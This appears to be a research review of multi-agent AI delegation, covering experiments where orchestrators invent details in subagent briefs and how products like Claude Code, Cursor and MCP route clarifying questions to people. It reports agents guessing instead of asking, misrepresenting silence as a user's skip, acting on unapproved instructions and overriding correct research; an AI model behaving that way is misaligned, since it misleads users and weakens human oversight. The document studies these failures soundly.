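Stojanovska and colleagues gave models lists of five book titles and asked for the release year of each, without mentioning that the titles were books. Of the titles they scored, 585 came out between 2014 and 2019, before the models' training data ended, and 100 came out in 2026, after it ended. The training data may identify an older title as a novel, but it can't include the 2026 novels, though it may include a song or film with the same name.

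They tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, in four arrangements:

- A single model answered from memory.
- A single agent could search the web and open pages.
- Under forced delegation, an orchestrator that couldn't search had to give each title to a subagent that could.
- Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer for a title itself if it knew the year.

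The subagent was a fresh copy of the same model. It received only its brief, returned only its final answer, and could not ask the orchestrator questions.

From memory, none of the models gave the right year for any of the 2026 books. The table shows how often they were right when they could search, either directly or through subagents.

| Model | Older books, single agent | Older books, forced delegation | 2026 books, single agent | 2026 books, forced delegation |
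|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 93% | 91% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74% | 63% | 85% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 83% | 90% | 81% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55% | 58% | 70% | 65% |

With older books, delegation made a clear difference only to gpt-oss-120b. It lowered GPT-5's score by 31 percentage points with 2026 books. There were only 20 lists of 2026 books, but a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is 80% to 100% for GPT-5 as a single agent and 46% to 72% with forced delegation. For Claude and Qwen, the single-agent and forced-delegation intervals overlap, so their smaller losses are less certain.

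The researchers ran the same comparison on Nobel laureates' ages, economic growth rates and product launch years. Across all four subjects and four models, single agents averaged 77% on older facts and 75% on recent ones. Agents forced to delegate also averaged 77% on older facts, but only 66% on recent ones.

### How often the added details were right

For the book lists, a language model compared the first brief for each title with the original request and picked out every detail the request didn't contain. For single agents, it used the first search query instead of a brief. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate, it named the medium, such as "novel", in up to 98% of its briefs about older books.

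Such additions can help. For example, one orchestrator added that Kristen Ashley wrote *Sebring*, which helped its subagent find the right book. The table below gives the percentage of added details that were correct.

| Model and arrangement | Medium, older books | Medium, 2026 books | Author, older books | Author, 2026 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single agent | 91 | 63 | 96 | 0 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 93 | 6 | 95 | 0 |
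| gpt-oss-120b, single agent | 58 | 28 | 80 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 58 | 21 | 72 | 0 |
| Claude, single agent | 99 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Claude, forced delegation | 64 | 0 | 100 | – |
| Qwen, single agent | 82 | – | 92 | – |
| Qwen, forced delegation | 69 | 22 | 69 | – |

When delegation was optional, 4% of the media GPT-5 added for 2026 books were correct, compared with 6% under the other kind of delegation.

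These percentages don't show how often a model added something. A zero in the author column could mean one wrong author or fifty, and the 100% for gpt-oss-120b as a single agent could rest on very few authors. A dash presumably means there was nothing to score.

Models seem able to treat an unfamiliar title differently from a familiar one. GPT-5 named authors much less often for 2026 books than for older ones, although all the authors it did name for those books were wrong. Claude and Qwen have no score for naming who wrote the 2026 books, which suggests that they stopped giving names.

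They were less careful about the medium. All four orchestrators still added media to some briefs about 2026 books, and most of these were wrong. Qwen did best, with 53% correct under optional delegation. This may be because an author's name is a specific fact, whereas there are only a few media to choose from and each sounds plausible. A reporting period is more like a medium, so an orchestrator that wouldn't invent an author might still write "full year".

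A wrong detail doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. When Claude was forced to delegate items about 2026 books, none of the media it added were correct, yet it answered 81% of the items correctly. Either it rarely added a medium, or its subagents often found the right answer despite the error.

The counts also mix confident inventions with open guesses such as "song or album", because the model that labelled the briefs had instructions to count both. Stojanovska and colleagues don't report checking these labels against human ones, though they did so for a different label.

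Orchestrators added more details than single agents did, but the orchestrators' instructions may partly explain this. The researchers told them to make each subtask "self-contained", which encourages an orchestrator to say what kind of work a title refers to. The single agent had no such instruction, and people and models tend to keep search queries short.

### A correct answer to the wrong question

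One of the 2026 books was *The Night We Met*, a novel by Abby Jimenez. There is also a song called "The Night We Met" by the band Lord Huron. GPT-5 handled the title as follows:

1. The request listed the title and asked for its release year, without naming a medium or an author.
2. The orchestrator told a subagent to find the release year of the song by Lord Huron.
3. The subagent replied "2015", which is correct for the song.
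4. The user got the wrong year for the book.

Only the orchestrator made a mistake. The subagent's answer matched its brief, so finding the error requires comparing the brief with the request, which mentions neither a song nor Lord Huron.

If the user had sent only this title, the question of which work they meant might have been principal-only. Here the other four titles were a clue because they were all books, but the orchestrator couldn't have recognised them from training either, and it had no search tool. It could have asked the subagent to list every work with that title, or to report back before choosing one. It could also have flagged its guess by writing, "This may be the Lord Huron song, but the user didn't say what kind of work it is."

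In another case, GPT-5's orchestrator asked its subagent for the release year of the most notable film called *The Calamity Club*, although the title on the list was a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The subagent's search results pointed to the novel three times, but it guessed 1913, and the orchestrator passed that year on. This fits the theory in "Theory: how an invented answer hides doubt from the rest of the system", because the subagent kept assuming that the title was a film, which the brief had presented as settled.

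Some orchestrators also relied on their own memory over a subagent's research. A subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator, running on gpt-oss-120b, recalled the year as 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers.

### Why a single agent can recover more easily

A single agent can also decide that *The Night We Met* is a song, but its context still contains the user's request, its own search query and the results. It can see that the word "song" came from its query and not from the user. If its searches for the other titles all turn up novels, it can go back and look for a novel with this title too.

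With delegation, neither agent has all of that information. The subagent has the search results but not the request, so it can't tell that the orchestrator added "song". The orchestrator has the request and its own brief, but it gets only the subagent's final answer. If that answer is just "2015", the orchestrator can't tell from it that a novel exists.

Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that wrong additions hurt single agents less because of this difference in memory. GPT-5's results as a single agent are consistent with this explanation. It got 37% of the media it added for 2026 books wrong, yet it gave the right year for 91% of those books. But it may simply have added fewer details than the orchestrator did, and a higher share of them were correct to begin with.

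Delegation also causes problems unrelated to invented details. When a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. GPT-5's largest loss was on recent economic growth rates, where its score fell from 89% to 35% even though the orchestrator has no medium to guess for a list of countries. In one example, an orchestrator kept sending subagents to the World Bank's website because none had reported that it was blocking them.

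Researchers could isolate the effect of memory by giving the subagent both the brief and the original request, as AOrchestra does, but the study didn't include this condition. If a subagent given both noticed that the user never mentioned a song and corrected the error, that would support the explanation.

Forbidding orchestrators to add anything would not be enough either, because it would also rule out useful details such as the author of *Sebring*.

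### Puzzles split between two agents

In a separate set of experiments, researchers gave each of two agents half the information and had them solve a puzzle together. The 32 puzzles included mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. In a maze, each agent saw about half the squares. The agents could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds, and both ran on the same model. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 50 runs per puzzle.

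They also tested single agents, which received either the whole puzzle or the two halves separately. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Kind of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both halves | Two agents, half each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and spaces | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 |
| Relationships | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 |
| Schedules and other constraints | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 |

Between 80% and 86% of the drop appeared only when two agents had to communicate. A single agent could combine the halves with little loss, so the reasoning wasn't the main difficulty.

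To find out why, the researchers had a language model describe what went wrong in 700 failed runs. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and assigned each theme to one of four stages of communication. The shares below are the totals for the themes in each stage.

| Stage | What should happen | Share of failure descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Each claim comes from an agent's own view or from something its partner said | 40% |
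| Querying | At least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact | 12% |
| Integration | An agent sets out the facts from both views before proposing an answer | 33% |
| Re-derivation | The partner works through the answer again before accepting it | 15% |

The 40% for grounding covers more than invention. Its largest theme, with 78 descriptions, is about incomplete statements, and the three themes about unchecked assumptions total 72 descriptions, or about 10%.

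Another language model, judging each stage separately, found faults at two or more stages in 67% of failed runs. In 13.9%, the only fault was that neither agent asked a specific question. Human experts agreed least about grounding, with a kappa of 0.40, because it is hard to decide which small claims in a long conversation have no source. The automatic labels matched the experts' majority view better, at 0.71.

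In one failure of grounding, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 were planning a route on a street map. The first agent couldn't see any walls, so it depended on its partner to say where they were. The partner swapped the rows and columns of its own map and reported walls where there were none. The first agent corrected some other coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned their route around the nonexistent walls. The partner misread real information rather than inventing it, but the first agent, like a subagent, had no way to check what it was told.

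Two copies of GPT-4o mini did poorly on a logic puzzle because neither asked for the facts it was missing. Each had six private clues, and they took turns announcing a clue and drawing conclusions. They filled in 12 cells and got one right.

A maze run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro is closer to the failure in which an orchestrator invents an answer. The first agent proposed a move to the right and asked what its partner could see on its map. The partner didn't answer the question and replied only with an instruction, "Move right to (0,1)". The first agent agreed and asked again, but the partner ended the conversation. The pair scored 0.083. Unlike an orchestrator faced with a question only the principal can answer, the partner had the missing information and could have shared it.

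Hernandez and Wilson (2026) also found, in *PARLEY*, that agents go along with one another too readily, whereas people in similar tasks tend to go wrong by assuming that others see what they see. They ran 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents with different information or tools, and 60.5% of the pairs completed their task. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and they relied on it to identify the errors in its own conversations.

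The researchers who split the puzzles tested whether instructions could change these habits. They told agents to give a source for every figure or mark it as assumed, to ask a specific question early on, to combine both views, and to rework each answer before accepting it. Together the instructions recovered about 38% of the loss. The recovery fell to 10% without the instruction to rework answers, 18% without the one to ask a question, and 28% without the one about sources. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the ranking is uncertain. But the recovery suggests that some of the failures come from communication habits that a prompt can change.

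### What might change when a subagent asks

In the delegation experiment, orchestrators added unsupported details to briefs without being asked for them. A subagent's question could make an orchestrator more careful by drawing attention to a missing detail. If a subagent asks, "Is this a book or a song?", the orchestrator may check the request and find that it doesn't say. But because the question calls for a reply, the orchestrator may instead just pick one of the two options. The puzzle experiments don't show whether questions make orchestrators more careful either, since each agent there usually had the facts its partner needed.

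Optional delegation is a little closer to inventing answers to clarifying questions, because the orchestrator had to judge whether it knew an answer or needed help. It answered from memory for 21% of items, sometimes wrongly. For instance, gpt-oss-120b recalled the wrong year and author for *The Room on Rue Amélie*, a 2018 novel, although it got the year right under forced delegation. But a subagent could look up these facts, and the orchestrator had nobody to ask about the user's wishes.

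An added detail can also prevent a question. "The Night We Met" could refer to several works, but the orchestrator wrote "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron", so the subagent had no reason to ask which one the user meant. A study that counted only invented answers to questions would miss this case.

The *Calamity Club* case would make a better test. The brief described a film, but the subagent found a novel. If the subagent were able to ask questions, it could report the conflict, and researchers could see whether the orchestrator reread the request and withdrew the word "film" or told the subagent to keep looking for a film.

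## How deployed agent products route questions to people

The subagents in the delegation experiment could not ask their orchestrator questions. In commercial products, a subagent's question may go directly to the human, only to the orchestrator, or to nobody, depending on the product. An orchestrator can invent an answer only if it receives the question.

### Whom a subagent can ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion that shows the human a question with suggested answers. *Create custom subagents* explains that Claude Code removes this tool from every ordinary subagent, even if the developer lists it among the subagent's tools. A fork keeps it because it gets the same tools as the conversation it branched from.

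An ordinary subagent can still write to the agent above it. Subagents run in the background by default, and those that do have a tool for sending messages. If another agent in the session has a name, the subagent also starts with a list of agents it can write to, including the main one. When the main agent receives a question, it can ask the human or reply by itself.

When a background subagent in Anthropic's Claude Code needs permission for an action, Claude Code shows the request to the human and names the subagent. No message from another agent counts as the human's approval. But a subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as "normal task direction". So the human decides whether a subagent may delete last year's revenue file, but the main agent can answer a question about which period to analyse, and the subagent will act on that answer.

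Claude Code also adds a header to the reports that subagents send back, stating that any claim of approval in the report is the subagent's own and carries no authority from the user. A similar header on the main agent's messages to subagents could identify which instructions came from the human and which from the main agent. Currently, the human has to notice a problem before they can intervene by opening the subagent's transcript and writing to the subagent directly.

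In Cursor, a subagent has fewer options. In *The Completion Bias*, Kolev described a subagent that was told to ask the human for the base branch (the version of the code that new work starts from) whenever the prompt didn't name one, but picked a branch itself. A Cursor employee replied that a subagent "cannot pause to ask you". It works in isolation and returns a single result, so even when told to stop and ask, it "completes by guessing".

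The employee also suggested that the subagent might never have run, because the main agent sometimes does the work itself without loading the subagent's rules. Adding a unique marker to the subagent's output would show whether it had run. Kolev had already written a rule against skipping the subagent, but didn't report trying the marker.

The employee's suggestions included having the main agent confirm the branch before delegating, and having the subagent stop at once and return "NEEDS_INPUT: base branch not provided". Under the second, the subagent reports the missing branch instead of silently guessing, but the decision passes to the main agent, which could choose a branch itself and start the subagent again.

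Kolev found a different workaround by making the subagent ask for the branch first, before it could look through the code and make assumptions. Kolev wrote that the agent always asked after that. It is unclear from the thread whether the subagent returned the question as its result or the main agent asked it, and this is one user's experience.

OpenAI offers developers a multi-agent feature in which a root agent creates subagents and writes the final response. Six built-in actions let agents create, message, assign work to, wait for, interrupt and list other agents, but none lets an agent ask the user a question. A subagent can send the root agent a question, which waits in a queue and doesn't start a new turn. OpenAI's sample program sends the root agent's text to the user and the subagents' text to a separate log.

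Developers can let a subagent consult the user without going through the root agent by defining a function that displays a question and returns the user's reply. Any agent can call such a function. Over ordinary web requests, the response ends only when every active agent has finished or is waiting for a function result, so the subagent may have to wait for the others before it gets an answer. A persistent connection lets the application pass the answer to the subagent while the others keep working.

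| Product | Can a subagent ask the human? | Can it ask the orchestrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Only a fork has the question tool | Yes, by message |
| Cursor, according to its staff | No | Only by ending its run and returning the question |
| OpenAI's multi-agent feature | Only through a function the developer adds | Yes, by message |

Claude Code and OpenAI's feature therefore both let a subagent ask its parent questions, as in Vstorm's library. In Cursor, the more likely failure is that the subagent guesses silently.

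### Briefs that Cursor's orchestrator rewrote

A subagent that can't ask questions depends heavily on its brief, and an orchestrator can add a lot to that brief. Nikolay_Kolev complained about Cursor's orchestrator doing this. The user had written to a subagent, "that looks great, now let's open PRs for all of these changes". (PRs, or pull requests, are proposals to merge changes into a shared codebase.) The orchestrator turned this sentence into a long brief with the project's background, a list of changed files, steps for each codebase and a template for the pull request descriptions. Kolev objected that the subagent already had the team's rules for pull requests, and that the added context was often out of date or wrong.

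The part of the brief that Kolev posted adds a branch name, marked as a guess by the word "likely". It also adds that "commits and pushes are authorized". That is a reasonable inference, since nobody can open a pull request for changes that exist only on their own machine. But the human didn't write it, and the subagent can't tell it from what the human did write.

Kolev shortened the brief before posting it, so readers can't check whether the rest was out of date. The Cursor employee who answered pointed to the instructions that call for detailed briefs, but wondered whether the model was also part of the cause. Early reports suggested that Composer 2.5 sometimes ignored direct requests, and the employee asked whether other models did the same. Kolev replied that the intermediary was unnecessary whatever the model, and the thread ends without an answer to the question.

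### What two protocols require

When agents and tools come from different companies, shared protocols set some of the rules for how agents ask questions. One such protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), lets one agent give a task to another. If the agent doing the work lacks information, it can put the task into a state called "input required", which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines as meaning that the agent "requires additional user input to proceed".

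The client may be software acting alone, even though the word "user" suggests a person. A2A defines the client as "an application or agent" that acts for a user or for another system. An early guide to A2A describes what happens after an agent asks for input only as "the client sends subsequent messages" under the same task number. None of these passages requires the client to consult a human. An orchestrator acting as the client could therefore answer the question itself, and the agent waiting for input would receive an ordinary message.

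AG2's *Advanced*, a documentation page for a toolkit that supports A2A, describes what happens when a remote agent needs input. The toolkit passes the agent's question to a function the developer has written, then returns the function's reply to the agent. In the page's example, the function waits for a person to type an answer, but a developer could just as easily write one that sends the question to a language model. AG2 also leaves the remote agent's question out of the final response, so a person who reads only that response wouldn't learn that an agent had asked anything.

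A2A has a separate state for tasks that need additional credentials, such as a login for another system. An invented answer would be easier to catch in that state, because the other system would reject a made-up password immediately.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside programs, called servers, that supply data and tools. The client is the part of the AI application that communicates with the server. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) introduced elicitation, a feature that lets servers request missing information "from users through the client". The client keeps control of how it interacts with the user.

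Later versions keep that division. Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, first developed by Anthropic, a server "MAY request information from a user" while it processes a client's request. The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". But it refers to the user's ability to review and decline a request, and the protocol requires clients to have an interface that makes clear which server is requesting information.

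These rules assume that a person will see the question, so MCP comes closer than A2A to requiring one, but they don't explicitly ban a client from filling in the answer itself. A client must declare in advance that it supports elicitation, and a server must not send a kind of request that the client hasn't declared. When nobody is available, as when an application runs overnight, the honest option is to leave elicitation undeclared, so the server shouldn't expect an answer from a user.

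A developer's code can also decide who answers Claude's questions in applications built with Anthropic's software kit for agents. The questions go to a function in the application, which returns the answers. The function may show the questions to a person, but the format of the reply doesn't guarantee that a person saw them.

### A 60-second timer in Claude Code

A product can also show a question to the user and then let the agent continue without an answer. In mid-2026, users reported that Claude Code version 2.1.198 did this when AskUserQuestion got no reply within 60 seconds. According to those reports, the agent received a message saying that the user hadn't answered and that it should use its own judgment.

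Thariq, the developer who maintains the tool, took responsibility on Hacker News and apologised. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. The timer was meant to help, and Anthropic's staff had liked it. Thariq wrote that the change should have been optional and included in the list of changes. Some users had come to rely on the tool as a safeguard, but Thariq wrote, "I did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate".

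Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.200 state that question dialogs no longer continue automatically by default and that users can turn on a timeout. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* lists timeout values including 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes and "never", which is the default.

People in the discussion disagreed about whether the timer was a good idea. The person whose article started it had sometimes left Claude to work for hours and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask something. A commenter had the opposite problem: they looked up an answer on a second monitor, and the agent moved on before they turned back. The same commenter pointed out that a popular add-on begins by asking about a product's requirements. Many of those questions are principal-only, and a minute may not be long enough to read them properly.

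The rule from "Theory: how an invented answer hides doubt from the rest of the system" explains why both groups are partly right. In that section's revenue example, guessing wasted 30 minutes on average. If the human is away for three hours and all the work has to stop, waiting wastes 180 minutes. But if the question is whether to delete the only copy of a file, the possible loss may be far greater than three hours' work. A single timer sets the same wait for both questions. One commenter similarly objected that questions about authorisation, missing information and preferences shouldn't share a timeout.

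Claude could at least see from the reported message that nobody had chosen, and could then tell the user which assumption it had made. But the main agent might not pass that information on to a subagent. Suppose a subagent asks for the reporting period, the main agent asks the human, and the timer runs out. If the main agent then replies "Analyze full year revenue", the subagent receives an unsupported instruction, even though the main agent had been informed that nobody chose.

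Unlike the original, the optional timeout that replaced it submits whichever option is currently selected, or no selection if the user hasn't chosen one, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026). It doesn't pick the option marked as recommended. Unless the agent learns that the timer submitted the answer, an option the user selected while still thinking would look like a decision.

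OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. OpenAI's *unrolling the codex agent loop* explains that a turn can end with a follow-up question for the user, and Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (2026) reports that a later version can ask without stopping work. Mercer's *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (2026) describes an optional field that lets the application resolve a question after a set time, which users have seen happen after 60 seconds. Mercer's article appeared on a software vendor's blog, but a commenter in the Claude Code discussion also mentioned a 60-second timeout in Codex.

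### A skip that no user made

Cursor had a fault that looked similar but gave the agent false information. *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (DevinBaillie, 2026) found that Cursor's question tool sometimes returned "Questions skipped by the user" when the user had done nothing. The message also instructed the agent to continue with the information it had. A real skip produced identical text, so the agent couldn't tell the two apart.

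DevinBaillie tested the fault by having an agent ask four kinds of question, twice each, and leaving them unanswered. All eight trials ended in a false skip, after waits ranging from about 18 minutes to 3 hours 17 minutes, with five longer than two hours. The wait could vary widely even for the same kind of question. Two of the skips came while DevinBaillie was using the computer. In an earlier overnight session, a false skip had come after 44 seconds.

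Cursor's staff confirmed the fault and said the tool didn't properly handle losing its network connection while waiting for an answer. When the connection closed after a period of inactivity, the unanswered question came back as an empty result, which Cursor turned into the message that the question had been skipped.

According to another user in the thread, the agent then wrote that the user had skipped the questions and that it was proceeding with defaults, and it changed files. The questions were still on the screen when the user returned. Anyone reading the transcript later would have concluded that the user had declined to answer. DevinBaillie also saw the questions wrongly reported as skipped while still filling in the answers. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, another report on Cursor's forum, describes typed answers disappearing when time ran out.

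Both products left an agent without an answer, but the message reported in Claude Code made the user's silence clear, whereas Cursor's presented it as the user's choice. The difference affects what the agent has reason to do next. A user who skips a question about the reporting period may be content with any period, so the agent has some reason to choose one, but a user who is at lunch has expressed no view. If the question is about deleting files, an agent that receives Cursor's message could mistake silence for consent.

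Ordinary software produced both messages, so neither was a confabulation by an orchestrating model. They show that an agent may carry on after a missing or false answer, but not how often a model would make up an answer itself.

DevinBaillie proposed separate messages for a skip and a timeout. In the meantime, DevinBaillie's agents followed a rule to ignore the skip, ask again in an ordinary message and end their turn. Cursor chose a different fix. Its staff later wrote that, from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting when a connection is idle, so a skip should no longer appear unless the user acts. They asked the users to check whether unexpected skips still appeared.

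An agent waiting for an answer can be hard to tell from one that is stuck. In *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs*, a user of version 3.15 reported that a session seemed to freeze. A reply explained that the turn "pauses for your answer", but also suggested reloading the window if no question appeared. The session may have been waiting normally or may have been stuck.

The staff's confirmation is good evidence of the false skips and their cause. The eight trials can't show how often false skips happened in normal use, because DevinBaillie deliberately left each question unanswered, and most people probably reply well before 18 minutes. People also have more reason to post about a fault than about a question that worked. Calculating a rate would require Cursor to publish how many questions its agents asked and how many ended in a false skip.

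### An answer that changed on the way

Even when a person answers clearly, the agent can receive a different answer. In *AskQuestion* (lincos, 2026), a Cursor user reported typing "treat it as cash" in reply to an agent's question. The agent received "treat it as bank payment" and wrote code accordingly, so somebody had to find the error and undo the work. Earlier in the session, the user had submitted answers, but the agent received a message that the user had interrupted the question.

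Cursor's staff promised several fixes to the tool in the next version but didn't explain what had changed the text. Another model may have reworded the answer, since the session was using background subagents, or ordinary software may have mixed up two pieces of text. If a model did it, it misstated the human's real answer rather than inventing one. The agent that wrote the code couldn't have known the answer had been changed, because the message looked like the user's own words.

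To avoid this error, the agent needs to receive the human's exact words by a route that other software can't alter. An instruction to ask the human more often wouldn't prevent it. Anthropic made a change of this kind to Cowork, another of its agent products. Developers can attach small programs, called hooks, that run after an agent uses a tool. In Cowork's cloud sessions, a hook can no longer replace the user's answer to a question asked with the AskUserQuestion tool, so Claude reads the original answer.

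## Tests of ways to prevent invented answers

A developer can guard against invented answers in five ways. The human, rather than the orchestrator, can answer the subagent's question, or the orchestrator can follow a better rule for when to ask the human. The orchestrator can also cite a source in its reply, the subagent can receive the human's original request, and another agent can check the finished work. Researchers have tested versions of all five, but only in related settings. In most of the tests, an agent questioned a simulated user directly, and none of the tests measured how often an orchestrator invented an answer for a subagent.

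### Sending the question to the human

In *ECLAIR*, Murzaku, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that combines ambiguities found by several agents into one question for the user. They built it for Adobe's assistant on a business data platform. When a user types a query, one agent looks for unclear wording, another checks whether the query could concern more than one Adobe product, and a third looks up names in the customer's database. Another component supplies definitions of Adobe's terms. A language model then uses these findings to decide whether to ask a question and what to ask. If the user types only "ABC", the system can ask whether that means the dataset or the customer segment of that name.

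The agents report ambiguities but don't resolve them, so no agent gets a chance to answer for the user. The researchers tested the system on 100 real queries that an existing component had failed to clear up from the chat history. Human annotators decided which queries needed a clarifying question. The baseline was GPT-3.5 with ten worked examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Baseline | ECLAIR |
|---|---|---|
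| Share of the system's questions that were necessary | 73.2% | 90.4% |
| Share of the necessary questions that the system asked | 83.3% | 63.5% |

These percentages are consistent with the baseline asking 82 questions, 22 of them unnecessary, and ECLAIR asking 52, 5 of them unnecessary. But ECLAIR also failed to ask a question on about 27 queries that needed one, compared with about 12 for the baseline. Murzaku and colleagues accept that tradeoff because their priority is to avoid bothering users. The tradeoff is worse for an orchestrator, which may invent an answer whenever it fails to ask. ECLAIR's agents also examine a query before work begins, so the test doesn't cover questions that arise during a task.

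In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks that agents could already do. They had a language model pick out pieces of each instruction, such as a file location or a spending limit, and delete one or two of them. They ran agents on the shortened versions to see whether the missing details mattered, and kept 285 versions from three benchmarks. They then gave the agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user that had the original instruction. The user answered only questions about the missing details and otherwise told the agent to use its best judgment.

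The table shows how often agents completed a task at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of many connected tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs.

| Model and benchmark | Original tasks | Details removed | Details removed, user available | Attempts in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
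| GPT-5.2, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, TheAgentCompany | 61.5% | 31.8% | 38.9% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |

The 100% scores on MCP-Atlas are partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only tasks that both of these models had completed at least once in three attempts. The models would probably fail some of those tasks on a second run even with nothing removed, so 78% may be closer to full recovery than it looks.

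Access to a user helped agents only when they used it. Sonnet asked the user questions in 11% of its code repair attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points. Many orchestrators in commercial products can already ask the human, so the harder problem may be getting them to do it.

An agent can also misinterpret a true answer. GPT-5.2 misinterpreted the user's reply in 30% of the attempts in which it asked a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash, according to a language model that judged the conversations. An orchestrator can introduce another error if it relays the human's answer in its own words.

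Pu and colleagues also compared ways of removing a detail. Replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file" could cause agents more trouble than deleting it, because the phrase often led them to make confident, wrong assumptions. A missing detail was sometimes easier to notice. If that holds for delegation, a brief that mentions "the relevant period" may be riskier than one that doesn't mention a period.

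### Deciding when a question is worth asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a method called REVOIR, which estimates how much a question would improve the result. It is a version of the expected-loss rule in "Theory: how an invented answer hides doubt from the rest of the system", with a language model supplying the estimates:

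1. The model lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the conversation.
2. It proposes actions and scores each one against every item on the list. The best average score, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting now, V_act.
3. It proposes questions and simulates the user's answer to each. After every simulated answer, it updates the weights and works out the value of the best action. The average of those values, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the answer, is the value of asking, V_ask.
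4. It asks if V_ask > V_act and otherwise acts.

Suppose the model gives the full year a weight of 0.5, the first quarter 0.3 and the fourth quarter 0.2. A report on the right period scores 1 and any other report scores 0. If the model acts now, its best choice is the full year, with an expected score of 0.5. Asking which period the user wants would always lead to the right report. After a penalty of 0.1 for asking, that gives an expected score of 0.9, so the model asks.

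A common alternative, maximising information gain, is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty most, but this can waste questions. It may be very unclear who will read the report, yet if every reader needs the same figures, finding out won't improve the result. In the example, asking about the reader would be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which is less than acting now.

The most relevant test used ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Questions about many of these preferences are close to principal-only, since nothing in the kitchen reveals the answers. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions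 as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about 6 percentage points.

The examples probably explain much of REVOIR's advantage over always asking, because without them it satisfied 50% to 52% of preferences, about the same as always asking. It did so with about one eleventh of the questions, which is stronger evidence that it chooses questions well. Even the best version left more than 40% of preferences unmet. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for asking a question close to zero in this test, so the results don't show how the method behaves when interruptions carry a large penalty.

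Their other benchmark consists of ambiguous factual queries. With GPT-5.4-mini, uncertainty-based methods came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4-mini an ordinary prompt and varied how much reasoning it did. At any setting above "low", it asked very few questions, and its accuracy didn't improve consistently. More reasoning alone may therefore not make an orchestrator consult the human more often.

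In one version of that benchmark, the user could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR relied more on corrections and asked fewer questions in that version, which makes sense when a correction takes little effort. But the simulated user had a clear goal and was set up to object whenever an answer missed it. A person reading a revenue report may not notice that it covers the wrong period, so an orchestrator that relies on corrections could guess too often.

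REVOIR needs many model calls for every decision, because the model has to imagine intentions, answers and actions. It also depends on which intentions the model imagines first. If they all involve the user wanting the full year, the simulated answers will agree and asking will appear worthless. The method can weigh only the doubts that the model produces, so it won't help an orchestrator that never considers another period.

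### The cost of interrupting people

People delegate partly to avoid answering questions. If ten subagents each ask three questions and the orchestrator forwards them all, the human has to answer 30. At five minutes each, that takes two and a half hours, during which the human is in effect doing the orchestrator's job.

This is a good objection to forwarding every question, but most questions may not need the human. In the customer-service simulations from the first section, 89.1% of decision steps required no information from the user. Nobody has shown that the same proportion applies here, but if it did, about three of the 30 questions would reach a person.

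Pu and colleagues tested whether a prompt can change how readily an agent interrupts the user. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas tasks with prompts that described the user's availability in different ways. The gain is the increase in the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed, compared with having no user to ask.

| How the prompt described the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
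|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer, so the agent shouldn't guess | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy, so the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Between the first row and the last, the number of questions fell by 53% and the gain by 35%. The agent dropped some of its less useful questions, but also some that mattered. The prompt about the busy user told the agent to make reasonable assumptions on minor points but didn't tell it to report them. An instruction to list those assumptions would add little work for the user, but the researchers didn't test one.

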